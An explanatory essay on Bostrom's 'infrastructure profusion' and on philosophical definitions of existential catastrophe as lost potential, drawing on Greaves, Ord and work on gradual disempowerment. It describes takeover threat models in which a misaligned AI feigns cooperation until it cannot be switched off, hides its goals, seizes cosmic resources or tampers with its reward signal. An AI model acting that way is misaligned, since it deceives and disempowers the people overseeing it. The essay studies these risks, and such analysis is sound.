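# Existential catastrophe as lost potential: could a misaligned superintelligence stop human values from being realised?

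## What the claim says and where it comes from

In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of the good it otherwise might have. In one of his examples, programmers build an AI whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Because more computing power improves its chance of settling the question, the AI converts the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

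Bostrom's general name for this outcome is infrastructure profusion. EA Forum's *Infrastructure profusion*, a glossary entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, follows his definition closely. It describes an AI that turns much of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal and so keeps humanity from realising its long-term potential. The accessible universe is the part that something leaving Earth now could reach, since the expansion of space carries the most distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. The definition therefore covers far more than the solar system in the example, and it measures the damage by what people and their descendants could have done with all that matter and energy.

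### Three malignant failure modes

Infrastructure profusion is one of three "malignant failure modes" in the book. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* calls a failed attempt to build superintelligence malignant if it results in an existential catastrophe. Most failed AI projects are harmless by comparison, because the system never does very much. Katja Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the book, that nobody gets a second try after a malignant failure. She added that the makers must already have succeeded at a great deal, since only an extraordinarily competent agent can fail on this scale.

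Perverse instantiation means the AI achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers did not foresee and would not want. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. Mind crime means the AI mistreats beings with moral standing that exist inside its computations. For instance, it might simulate human minds to learn about human psychology, then destroy them.

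The boundaries between the three are not sharp. The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), treats infrastructure profusion as a special case of perverse instantiation. There is some reason to keep them apart, though, because the AI that paralyses faces has delivered something its makers would not recognise as what they asked for, whereas the Riemann AI may deliver the correct answer its makers asked for, and the ruin comes entirely from how it gets that answer.

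Bostrom's other examples follow the same pattern. An AI built to maximise its future reward signal might seize control of the signal and fix it at full strength. On Danaher's reading in the IEET commentary, it would then take over all available resources to serve that one aim. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would seek the same resources to make paperclips. Bostrom argues that even a modest target, such as a fixed number of paperclips, might not stop the AI from seeking them.

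### What the scenario takes for granted

Bostrom's working definition of a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. Fitch quotes this definition in *Letter from Utopia*, at the start of an interview with Bostrom. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The Riemann AI's final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and computronium is only a means to that goal.

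A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers, or people generally, would want it to have. The difference can be an omission. The makers of the Riemann AI wanted the answer, but they also wanted to go on living, and they left that out of its goal. Bostrom accepts that such a clever AI might know what they meant. It would still pursue the goal they built into it, and their intentions would matter to it only so far as knowing them was useful. It could use that knowledge to appear cooperative until nobody could switch it off.

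The claim draws on two theses from Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence doesn't necessarily bring benevolence, and a very capable agent could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, including resources and survival. In this scenario, a superintelligence could endanger people without malice, because they are made of matter it could use and depend on more such matter to live.

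The AI must also be strong enough that nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one agent can impose its goals on the world. Danaher's IEET reconstruction includes it as a "first mover thesis", according to which the first superintelligence could gain such an advantage over every other intelligence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book's central argument, has a corresponding premise called "Superpower", which is that the AI has the cognitive and physical means to control any resource on Earth, including humans.

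Both reconstructions lead to a conclusion about danger to human beings, and the seminar's version ends with the extinction of human civilisation. The claim about lost potential is in one respect wider. If an AI left everyone now alive in comfort on Earth but took the rest of the reachable universe for its own project, human civilisation would not be extinct. The outcome could still fit the definition of infrastructure profusion, because nearly everything humanity might have gone on to do would be out of reach.

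### Axiological potential, from 2002 to 2014

In Bostrom's terms, such an AI destroys humanity's axiological potential. Axiology, according to *An Axiology of Aesthetics for Existential Risk*, "asks what is valuable" and what makes it so. Axiological potential is then the value that humanity and its descendants could still bring about. The term leaves open what that value consists of, which might be happy lives, or knowledge, art and just institutions, or things nobody has yet thought of. The same paper criticises writers on existential risk for mostly either professing agnosticism on this question or settling on the well-being of individuals.

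Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy all Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes disasters that are terrible but endurable, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, from which humanity could eventually recover. The second half of the definition matters most here because it allows for an existential disaster that people survive.

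Bostrom sorted these disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into anything much greater. In a "shriek", some form of advanced civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation arises but then slides slowly and irrevocably towards a state with little or nothing left of what people value.

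Badly programmed superintelligence is on the list twice. Among the bangs is an early version of the Riemann story, in which people tell a superintelligence to solve an unnamed mathematical problem and it makes the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Among the shrieks is a superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. (The AI is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, which makes it awkward to say when its victory ends "Earth-originating intelligent life".)

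Bostrom did not invent the mathematical version. He referred readers to a 2001 work on "Friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for further analysis, and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In 2002, Bostrom described the error as promoting a subgoal to the rank of a "supergoal", as if the designers had mislabelled one item in a sound list of aims. By 2014 he was making the somewhat broader argument that many innocent-looking goals, taken exactly as stated, would lead to the same outcome.

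Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" starts from the fact that stars give off unused energy that could in principle support an enormous number of lives. Every delay in using it therefore wastes some of that potential. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes a small fraction of the total, whereas a catastrophe that closes off the future wastes nearly all of it. So anyone who wants the most value in the long run should care more about avoiding such a catastrophe than about avoiding delay.

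Ten years later, Bostrom (2013) set out the sums again in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. Biological humans spread through the accessible universe could have at least 10^34 years of life. Minds running on computers could have at least 10^54, a figure he took from the 2003 paper.

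Even with the smallest of these numbers, 10^16 lives, reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Bostrom explicitly assumed that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He called this the simplest case and said that one could relax the assumptions. He used the size of the stakes to support a rule of thumb he had already proposed in 2002, called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

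The 2013 paper also restated the definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to destroy, drastically and for good, its "potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" was now part of the definition. Four new classes replaced the bangs and whimpers: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Flawed realization is closest to the Riemann case. Humanity, which Bostrom takes to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, comes close to the highest technology possible, but in a way that realises only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later put right. In his example, machines replace biological minds and turn out not to be conscious, so the civilisation could be immensely rich and productive with nobody there to enjoy it.

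A takeover near the beginning would do so much harm because almost all the value, if there is any, comes late. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation at the peak of its technology starts with one planet and perhaps some of its neighbourhood, and Bostrom reckons it would need billions of years to acquire even 1% of the resources it could eventually have. The important thing early on is who or what directs the expansion, and towards which ends. He wrote that if humanity reaches technological maturity without a dismal and irreparable flaw, it has a good chance of realising its "astronomical axiological potential".

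*Superintelligence* followed a year later, and its concept of infrastructure profusion gave that abstract flaw a concrete cause, a powerful agent with the wrong final goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI could end or ruin civilisation, still describes irreversible collapse as the loss of humanity's "long-term potential", even if some people remain alive. It lists permanent disempowerment separately, as an outcome in which people lose any meaningful influence over the future but may still live in prosperity.

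### The claim in five steps

The claim rests on five premises, though Bostrom did not lay them out as a numbered argument. They require very different kinds of evidence, and the claim would fail differently depending on which one was false.

1. A superintelligence could take most of the reachable universe and hold on to it. This is a matter for physical calculation: how fast probes could travel, how much energy they would need, how far the expansion of space would let them go, and whether anything could dislodge what they had built. If the answer is no, an AI might still kill everyone, but most of the universe would never have been at stake.

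2. A misaligned superintelligence would in fact take it. Here the evidence consists of philosophical arguments about goals, mathematical theorems about what agents with various goals tend to do, and tests of present AI systems. Surveys of experts add their estimates of how likely such an outcome is.

3. The result would have little value. No experiment can establish this, because it turns on what is worth having. Philosophers approach it through thought experiments, asking for example whether a universe full of computronium would be worthless if the machines were conscious, or if they enjoyed their work.

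4. Humans and their descendants would otherwise have done much better. An AI destroys only as much potential as humanity had a real prospect of fulfilling, and a civilisation under human control might also waste the stars or fill them with misery. Models of future value try to put numbers on the difference between the two futures.

5. A loss of this kind counts as an existential catastrophe. That depends partly on conceptual analysis, since someone has to say what potential is, whose it is, and how much of it must go before the word "catastrophe" applies. It depends also on whether possible people and unrealised achievements matter morally in the way the sums of 2003 and 2013 assume. Surveys of the public bear on this indirectly, by recording how bad people judge such a loss to be when everyone alive survives it.

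## Definitions: what it means for potential to be lost

Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the destruction of potential as well as premature extinction, but he did not define potential, so it is hard to tell when an event has destroyed it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, kept the term "potential". In *The precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that losing our potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures". In such futures, humanity might be extinct, unable ever to rebuild a collapsed civilisation, or stuck in a civilisation with little or no value.

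Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The most thorough analysis of such definitions is Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023; published in *The Monist* in 2024). Greaves treats Ord's definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because extinction would leave humanity with no potential.

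Ord used "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that people might give rise to, and he counted what humanity could do for animals and other beings as part of its potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that he put humans at the centre because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral argument.

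### Why extinction is too narrow

Greaves rejects the simpler definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction, for two reasons. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition would have to specify premature extinction. Second, premature extinction need not be bad, from an impartial point of view, if other intelligent and sentient beings take our place. She counts AI among the possible successors. A footnote adds that even an AI with no feelings might, after humans had gone, create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well, in which case its takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. On her approach, whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on what the AI would do with the universe.

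Bostrom counts every premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life as an existential catastrophe, though he concedes that some theories of value would judge a few of these extinctions relatively benign.

Humanity can also lose its potential without going extinct. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people conserve giant pandas. In other cases, extinction comes after the main loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagined a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years with no possibility of rebellion, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. A definition that counted only extinction would place the catastrophe at the eruption,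 even though humanity had already lost most of its potential when the regime took power.

### Three readings of "potential"

One measure of "potential" that Greaves considers is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, potential can fall but never rise, because a future that is impossible today cannot become possible tomorrow. She compares a loss of potential to skipping a party, which might permanently rule out a lifelong relationship with someone you would have met there.

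Hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, there is in principle a tiny but nonzero chance that a quantum fluctuation would restore humanity down to the last atom. So if potential means the best future that is still possible, no catastrophe could destroy it. Greaves argues against fixing this by counting only realistic possibilities, because a possibility's probability is what makes it realistic, and once probabilities matter, it is more natural to work with expected value.

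Greaves also gives a more realistic case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Greaves doesn't assign values to the outcomes, so suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100, and that extinction and a permanent dictatorship are each worth 0. If humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing before the takeover and a 1% chance afterwards, the expected value falls from 50 to 1, a loss of 98%. The best possible future is still worth 100, so measuring potential by the best case would show no loss.

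A misaligned superintelligence in control of the reachable universe might still have a 1% chance of breaking down and leaving people in charge again. It would be strange if that chance meant the takeover was not an existential catastrophe.

Greaves also rejects defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. Ord considers this definition in a note, and it has some appeal, since we often use "potential" for what a person could do with enough effort. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. Suppose dictators seize power in a coup. They are part of humanity, so if everyone behaved as well as possible, they would step down. On this definition, the coup would therefore do little damage to humanity's potential.

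This objection is weaker when the ruler is a machine. If people could not regain control however well they behaved, their potential would be lost on this reading too. The objection still applies if people gradually hand power to AI systems and never take it back, though they could.

The remaining option is ordinary expected value, and Greaves concludes that we should understand potential this way. "Loss of potential" and "loss of expected value" are then theoretically equivalent, but she thinks using expected value in the official definition is less confusing. Someone who prefers a different theory of decisions under uncertainty can substitute that theory's measure of how good humanity's prospects are without affecting her argument. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a definition based on expected value, arguing that "potential isn't binary" because a regime can curtail it severely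 without eliminating it.

### Measuring the loss

Greaves turns this into an inequality. Leaving out the labels she uses for the person making the judgement and the time, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α(E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of a possible history of the world, and p is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports for those histories. E[V, p] is the expected value of the future as things stand. p_C is the same set of probabilities, adjusted for C happening. X is humanity going immediately but painlessly extinct, and p_X is the matching adjustment for X. The left-hand side is the expected value that would be lost if C happened, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that would be lost through immediate extinction. α is a fraction smaller than 1 that sets how large the loss from C has to be relative to the loss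 from extinction. Greaves suggests 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

In the dictatorship example, the takeover reduces expected value by 49 and extinction would reduce it by 50, so the takeover passes either threshold. The fraction can also be larger than 1. If life under a permanent regime were miserable enough to be worth −10, the expected value after the coup would be −8.9, a loss of 58.9, or about 118% of the loss from extinction.

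The inequality compares differences in value, so it does not depend on where the zero point lies. It relies on premature extinction being enormously bad, which Greaves acknowledges some people deny. They may give great priority to preventing suffering, believe that humans do more harm to other species than good, or doubt that failing to bring new people into existence is a loss. If extinction involved no loss of value, the right-hand side would be zero and even the slightest loss would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says such people would need a different benchmark and leaves open what it should be. Some other accounts of existential risk do not rest on the value of the whole future.

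The expected value of the future can collapse even if the future people think most likely stays the same. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth a million, because humanity settles the galaxy, and a 99% chance of a future worth 100. The expected value is 10,099. An event that rules out settlement and leaves a future worth 100 removes about 99% of that value, even though humanity would almost certainly have ended up with that future anyway. In the online discussion after the announcement of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter doubted that such an event should be called a catastrophe. Another participant replied that this was exactly the kind of case Bostrom had in mind. An AI that left the Earth alone and took everything else would be a catastrophe of this sort, and anyone who shares the commenter's doubt will probably find much of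 the argument from lost potential unconvincing.

### Learning the bad news

Applying the inequality requires a rule for getting from p to p_C. The obvious rule is conditioning, which means working out what the evidence would support if you learned that C had happened. Greaves tests this rule with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim, and people organise a resistance in the reasonable hope of winning. But the regime's AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent, and only the inner circle knows. Everyone else might find out later.

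Suppose that before the discovery, people's evidence supports a 10% probability that the regime is permanent. If a permanent regime is worth 0 and a successful rebellion leads to a future worth 100, the expected value is 90. The discovery might raise the probability of permanence to 99% and cut the expected value to 1. It would then count as an existential catastrophe, even though it changed only what people know about the regime, which was just as permanent the day before.

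One participant in the 2015 discussion objected that this way of thinking implies we should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. Greaves is less worried about the practical consequences. She thinks we plausibly can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely, so nobody would have reason to try to avoid the discovery. Still, she would prefer to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe, not a catastrophe itself.

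Her solution is a rule called counterfactual imaging. Instead of working out what the discovery would indicate, we work out what it would bring about, and we leave alone anything that it would not cause. Finding a secret document does not make a regime permanent. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 90, and the discovery costs nothing. The takeover itself is another matter, because the arrival of a regime that really is permanent does cause the loss. (The rule has an odd side effect. Since the probability of permanence stays low, most of the imagined worlds in which people find the evidence are worlds in which it is misleading.)

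The distinction comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choices that are evidence of a good result but do nothing to produce it. It would also apply to AI. If tests showed that a powerful system had been hiding its real goals and that nobody could remove it, the results would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have happened earlier, when the system became impossible to remove.

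Defining expected value with objective probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did, gives the same verdict. The reply to commenters in the 2015 discussion was that this choice was meant to stop discoveries from counting as catastrophes themselves. On this approach, the chance that the regime will last is close to 1 from the moment it locks itself in, whatever anyone believes. But it is hard to say which probabilities are the objective ones. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a probability of 1 at all times, and no event ever changes the expected value.

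Greaves therefore looks at chances in higher-level theories, such as theories of politics. John F. Kennedy was using that sort of chance when he put the odds of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many levels of theory, and it isn't clear which level is the right one.

Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, partly to avoid this complication. Bostrom's 2013 paper also used probability in roughly this sense. He wrote that an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Evidential probabilities also have a drawback, which Greaves calls the "problem of old catastrophes". If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone knows it, the probabilities of 2023 already include the takeover, so adjusting for it makes no difference. It then seems that the takeover was never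 a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging it by the evidence people had before it happened.

### Judging by what actually happens

A simpler definition is that an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Greaves considers this reasonable, but it means that nobody could be certain at the time that a catastrophe had happened. For example, if a dictatorship looked 99% likely to last, there would be about a 99% probability that it was an existential catastrophe.

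More strangely, trivial acts could count as existential catastrophes under this definition. Suppose you help somebody across the road. The slight delay affects when people meet and which children they have, and a century later one of the resulting people sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Your help would then qualify because it caused the loss of most of the future's value.

Greaves doesn't think this objection is decisive. She calls the result "arguably a little strange" but allows that it might be correct. The result would not give anyone a reason to stop helping people across roads, because for all we know, refusing to help is just as likely to end in disaster.

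We could avoid the result by counting only the harm contained in the event itself. We call the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 a catastrophe partly because the deaths were part of it. But that restriction would exclude the main examples of existential catastrophe, since nearly all their harm is spread over the rest of the future. The other option is to count only effects that somebody could reasonably have predicted. Greaves points out that this is already close to a definition based on expected value, so we may as well adopt one.

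### "Permanent" and "drastic"

Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent as well as large. She added the permanence requirement because of an admittedly unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected total from 2200 onwards, and tortures them all for their whole lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as the loss from extinction, but it is confined to the period before 2200, whereas the losses people actually worry about lower the value of the whole future. Greaves sees the permanence requirement as a way to keep attention on those lasting losses.

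Defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss causes trouble if "permanent" means that nobody can ever undo it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord described a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Entering it seems to be an existential catastrophe, because we should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other. But if people do escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this problem by using expected value in their definition, so entering the regime is a catastrophe whether or not people later escape. If the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe. In the numerical example, the second loss is only 1, but that is all the expected value humanity has left.

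Greaves can say much the same if we judge permanence by the probabilities at the time of the takeover. In a footnote, she suggests checking, for each later date, whether the event has removed a large fraction of the expected value from that date onwards. The sadist's crime fails this test for dates after 2200, but the dictatorship passes it because a 1% chance of escape leaves the prospects poor for every later date.

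Arepo (2022) proposes dropping the category altogether in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a post from the effective altruism community. Arepo argues that a collapse or a dictatorship that keeps humanity on Earth is so bad mainly because people then die out much sooner than they would have in space, which makes it a form of premature extinction. If "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is improbable, it is a matter of degree, and on some assumptions our chances of reaching the stars are already low enough for us to be in an unrecoverable state. Arepo thinks it would be clearer to estimate the expected loss from each event directly.

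Arepo admits that the first argument doesn't work for a government that rules the universe until its heat death, and infrastructure profusion is much more like that than like a collapse on Earth. The second argument is harder to answer. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines lock-in as a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, so its definition also depends on probability. But the vagueness seems tolerable as long as people say roughly how unlikely they mean.

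The size of the loss is vague too. Ord deliberately did not set a threshold, but he wrote that in an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes adding "the vast majority" to his definition and using a different term for smaller lasting losses. Greaves's lower figure of 50% is much more inclusive than either. If an AI took 60% of the reachable universe and left the rest to people, and value rose in proportion to resources, that would be an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not at 90%.

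A loss can fall far below any of these thresholds and still matter more than a change in the risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with the choice of whether to create a strong world government. The government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian character would make future civilisation 5% less valuable at all times. If survival without the government is worth 100, creating it lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, because removing the risk of extinction adds 1 and the lasting damage subtracts 5.

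Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, still recommends the government, because a 5% loss is not drastic and so doesn't count. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* doubts that they do. It recommends paying attention to "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This dispute depends partly on how good a future under human control would be, but the example shows that an outcome can be very bad without being an existential catastrophe.

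### Existential hope

An event could also greatly increase the future's expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They called the chance of one "existential hope", by analogy with existential risk. The origin of life was probably an example of a eucatastrophe, since it may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. Escaping from the dictatorship would be another. Greaves finds the idea useful there because it lets us say that the takeover was a catastrophe even though a stroke of luck later made up for it.

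She lists "friendly" advanced AI among the possible future examples. In her simple model, whether it would qualify depends on what people already expect. Suppose the future is worth 100 if superintelligence goes well, 10 if it goes badly, and 0 if humanity goes extinct at once. If the two outcomes of superintelligence are equally likely, the expected value is 55. Success would raise it by 45 and failure would lower it by 45, about 82% of the expected value either way. Anything that makes success more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. But if success is already 95% likely, the expected value is 95.5. Success would then add only 4.5, while failure would lower it by 85.5, or about 90%. Failure would still be a catastrophe, but success would not be a eucatastrophe, because people already expect an outcome nearly that good.

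### Should we keep the word "potential"?

No published reply to Greaves appears to defend the older wording, but there is some case for it. In the discussion of the 2015 report, eight years before her paper, one commenter argued that a definition based on expected value is correct but needs translating before it has any practical meaning. The commenter thought "potential" was easier to apply and worked with many different systems of values. Others complained that "value" is so open to interpretation that people with different beliefs would disagree about which events were catastrophes. Bostrom's "desirable" has the same problem, and neither word specifies whether value means value by human standards.

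Ord had a different reason for not committing himself. Convergence Analysis reports that he deliberately did not define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. That leaves room for people who think expected value is the wrong measure. This is a fairly small advantage, because Greaves already allows them to substitute another measure.

The older term, "potential", also draws attention to how much better things could be. Ord held that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, merely locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compared this to parents choosing not to educate their child, even though the child might not suffer in the meantime. Under a definition based on expected value, whether lock-in counts as a catastrophe depends on how likely improvement was. If humanity was never likely to do much better than it does now, locking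 in the present would lose little expected value, even if a wonderful future had been possible.

The best argument for keeping "potential" is probably that it separates being unable to do something from failing to do it. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Expected value does not capture this difference, because it falls by the same amount whether an AI shuts people out of the reachable universe or people become almost certain to neglect it by choice. Many people would feel that only the first case takes something away from humanity. Greaves's example of dictators shows that this feeling is hard to build into a definition, because the dictators are also part of humanity and their choices shut everyone else out.

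## Comparing accounts of existential risk on the same futures

Greaves's definition measures a catastrophe by the expected value it removes from the future. Other writers look instead at whether humans survive, who ends up in control, how much suffering follows, or what happens to people who are already alive. An AI that kills everyone tomorrow is a catastrophe on all of these accounts, so their differences are easy to miss. The accounts differ on less familiar futures, such as these seven.

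- Extinction: an engineered pandemic kills everyone this century. No other intelligent species or machine ever takes humanity's place.
- Dead conversion: a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone and turns the reachable universe into computers working on one problem. None of the machinery is conscious.
- Comfortable survivors: the same AI takes the same resources but leaves the Earth alone. People live there in health and plenty, but they can never leave or influence what the AI does.
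- Conscious successors: humanity dies out and a civilisation of AI systems spreads through the universe in its place. The systems are conscious, and their lives are as rich as the best human lives.
- Permanent dictatorship: a small group of people uses obedient AI systems to take over the world and make revolt impossible. Everyone else lives in poverty and fear for as long as humanity lasts.
- Slow loss of influence: firms, voters and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems, which do the work better. Nobody seizes power and people stay prosperous, but in the end they can't take control back.
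- Vast suffering: an AI fills the reachable universe with conscious minds that spend most of their existence in pain. Humans survive in comfort on Earth and can do nothing about it.

Some of the verdicts depend on a further assumption, that without these events humanity would have had a fair chance of settling much of the reachable universe and living well there.

### Counting only extinction

The simplest alternative to defining existential catastrophe as lost potential is to reserve the word "existential" for the end of humanity's existence. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage talk of value, and people could agree on whether an event counted without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Greaves finds that, among the definitions in the literature, only those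 based on extinction are purely descriptive.

Greaves is not convinced that this is much of a gain. Researchers can use value judgements to decide that a scenario such as AI lock-in deserves attention, then study it in neutral terms. And with a descriptive definition, people would agree on which events were existential catastrophes but still disagree about whether those events were bad.

The most careful version she considers is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The word "sentient", which does not appear in Bostrom's definition, matters because without it an AI that killed everyone might itself count as surviving intelligent life. Under this version, dead conversion is an extinction and the arrival of conscious successors is not. The word also makes the definition less neutral, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine is sentient.

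Every version of the extinction account leaves out permanent tyranny. Greaves argues that even people who don't think extinction would be enormously bad are likely to want a category that includes such tyranny.

The choice also affects how large the risk from AI appears. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people are scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that ruined every major institution would still need another way to kill the survivors. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore give very different figures for "existential risk" if one counted only extinction.

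### Losing control

The same analysis, published in October 2026, distinguishes three things humanity could permanently lose. Biological survival means that some members of *Homo sapiens* are alive. Civilisational capacity is the organisation, technology and knowledge people need to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Meaningful agency is people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People can have this agency without supervising every machine.

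The number of people a catastrophe kills does not determine how much of humanity's potential is lost. A catastrophe could kill most people but leave the survivors with a good chance of rebuilding, and a large, healthy population could have no say in its future. The paper therefore warns against using the number of deaths to measure how bad an outcome is. It also divides the total probability of an existential outcome between outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and outcomes that do not.

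An example with invented numbers shows why the second part matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale, and that humanity would avoid all three permanent losses in 80% of such cases. The remaining 20% of cases add 2 percentage points to the total risk. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose their agency without any catastrophe, the total is 7%, and an analyst who looked only at catastrophes would miss 5 of those 7 percentage points.

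There are two good reasons to treat disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right. First, people have a claim to govern themselves whatever the far future is worth, so nobody needs to estimate that worth to see that an AI has violated the claim. Second, while people can still change course, they can correct most of their other mistakes, including mistakes about what is valuable.

An AI could instead take permanent control and then govern far better than people would have. Its takeover might be a stroke of luck in terms of expected value, but it would still be a catastrophe in terms of agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't really choose between these views, because it treats agency as important for the sake of potential. It classes disempowerment as existential only when the loss of agency is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and it acknowledges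 that this involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

Permanent dictatorship raises a different difficulty because the people in charge are human. The paper simplifies humanity's agency to a number between 0 and 1, and notes that this number does not specify how influence is distributed among people. If ten people control everything and eight billion control nothing, it is not obvious whether "humanity" has lost its agency. Most people would surely say it has, but that judgment depends on how widely people share power as well as on whether humans or machines hold it.

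### Catastrophe without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI ever plots against them. The paper argues that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

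If AI systems did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and people would lose much of their power as consumers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue. An automated army would also remove an old safeguard, soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

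Attempts to fix one part of the system can weaken another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge would also tend to lose out to those that did not.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today but have less and less influence over what the economy does. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into vast computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose. This closely resembles infrastructure profusion, except that no single agent has to want it. Kulveit and colleagues call it "an enormous loss of human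 potential" even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses.

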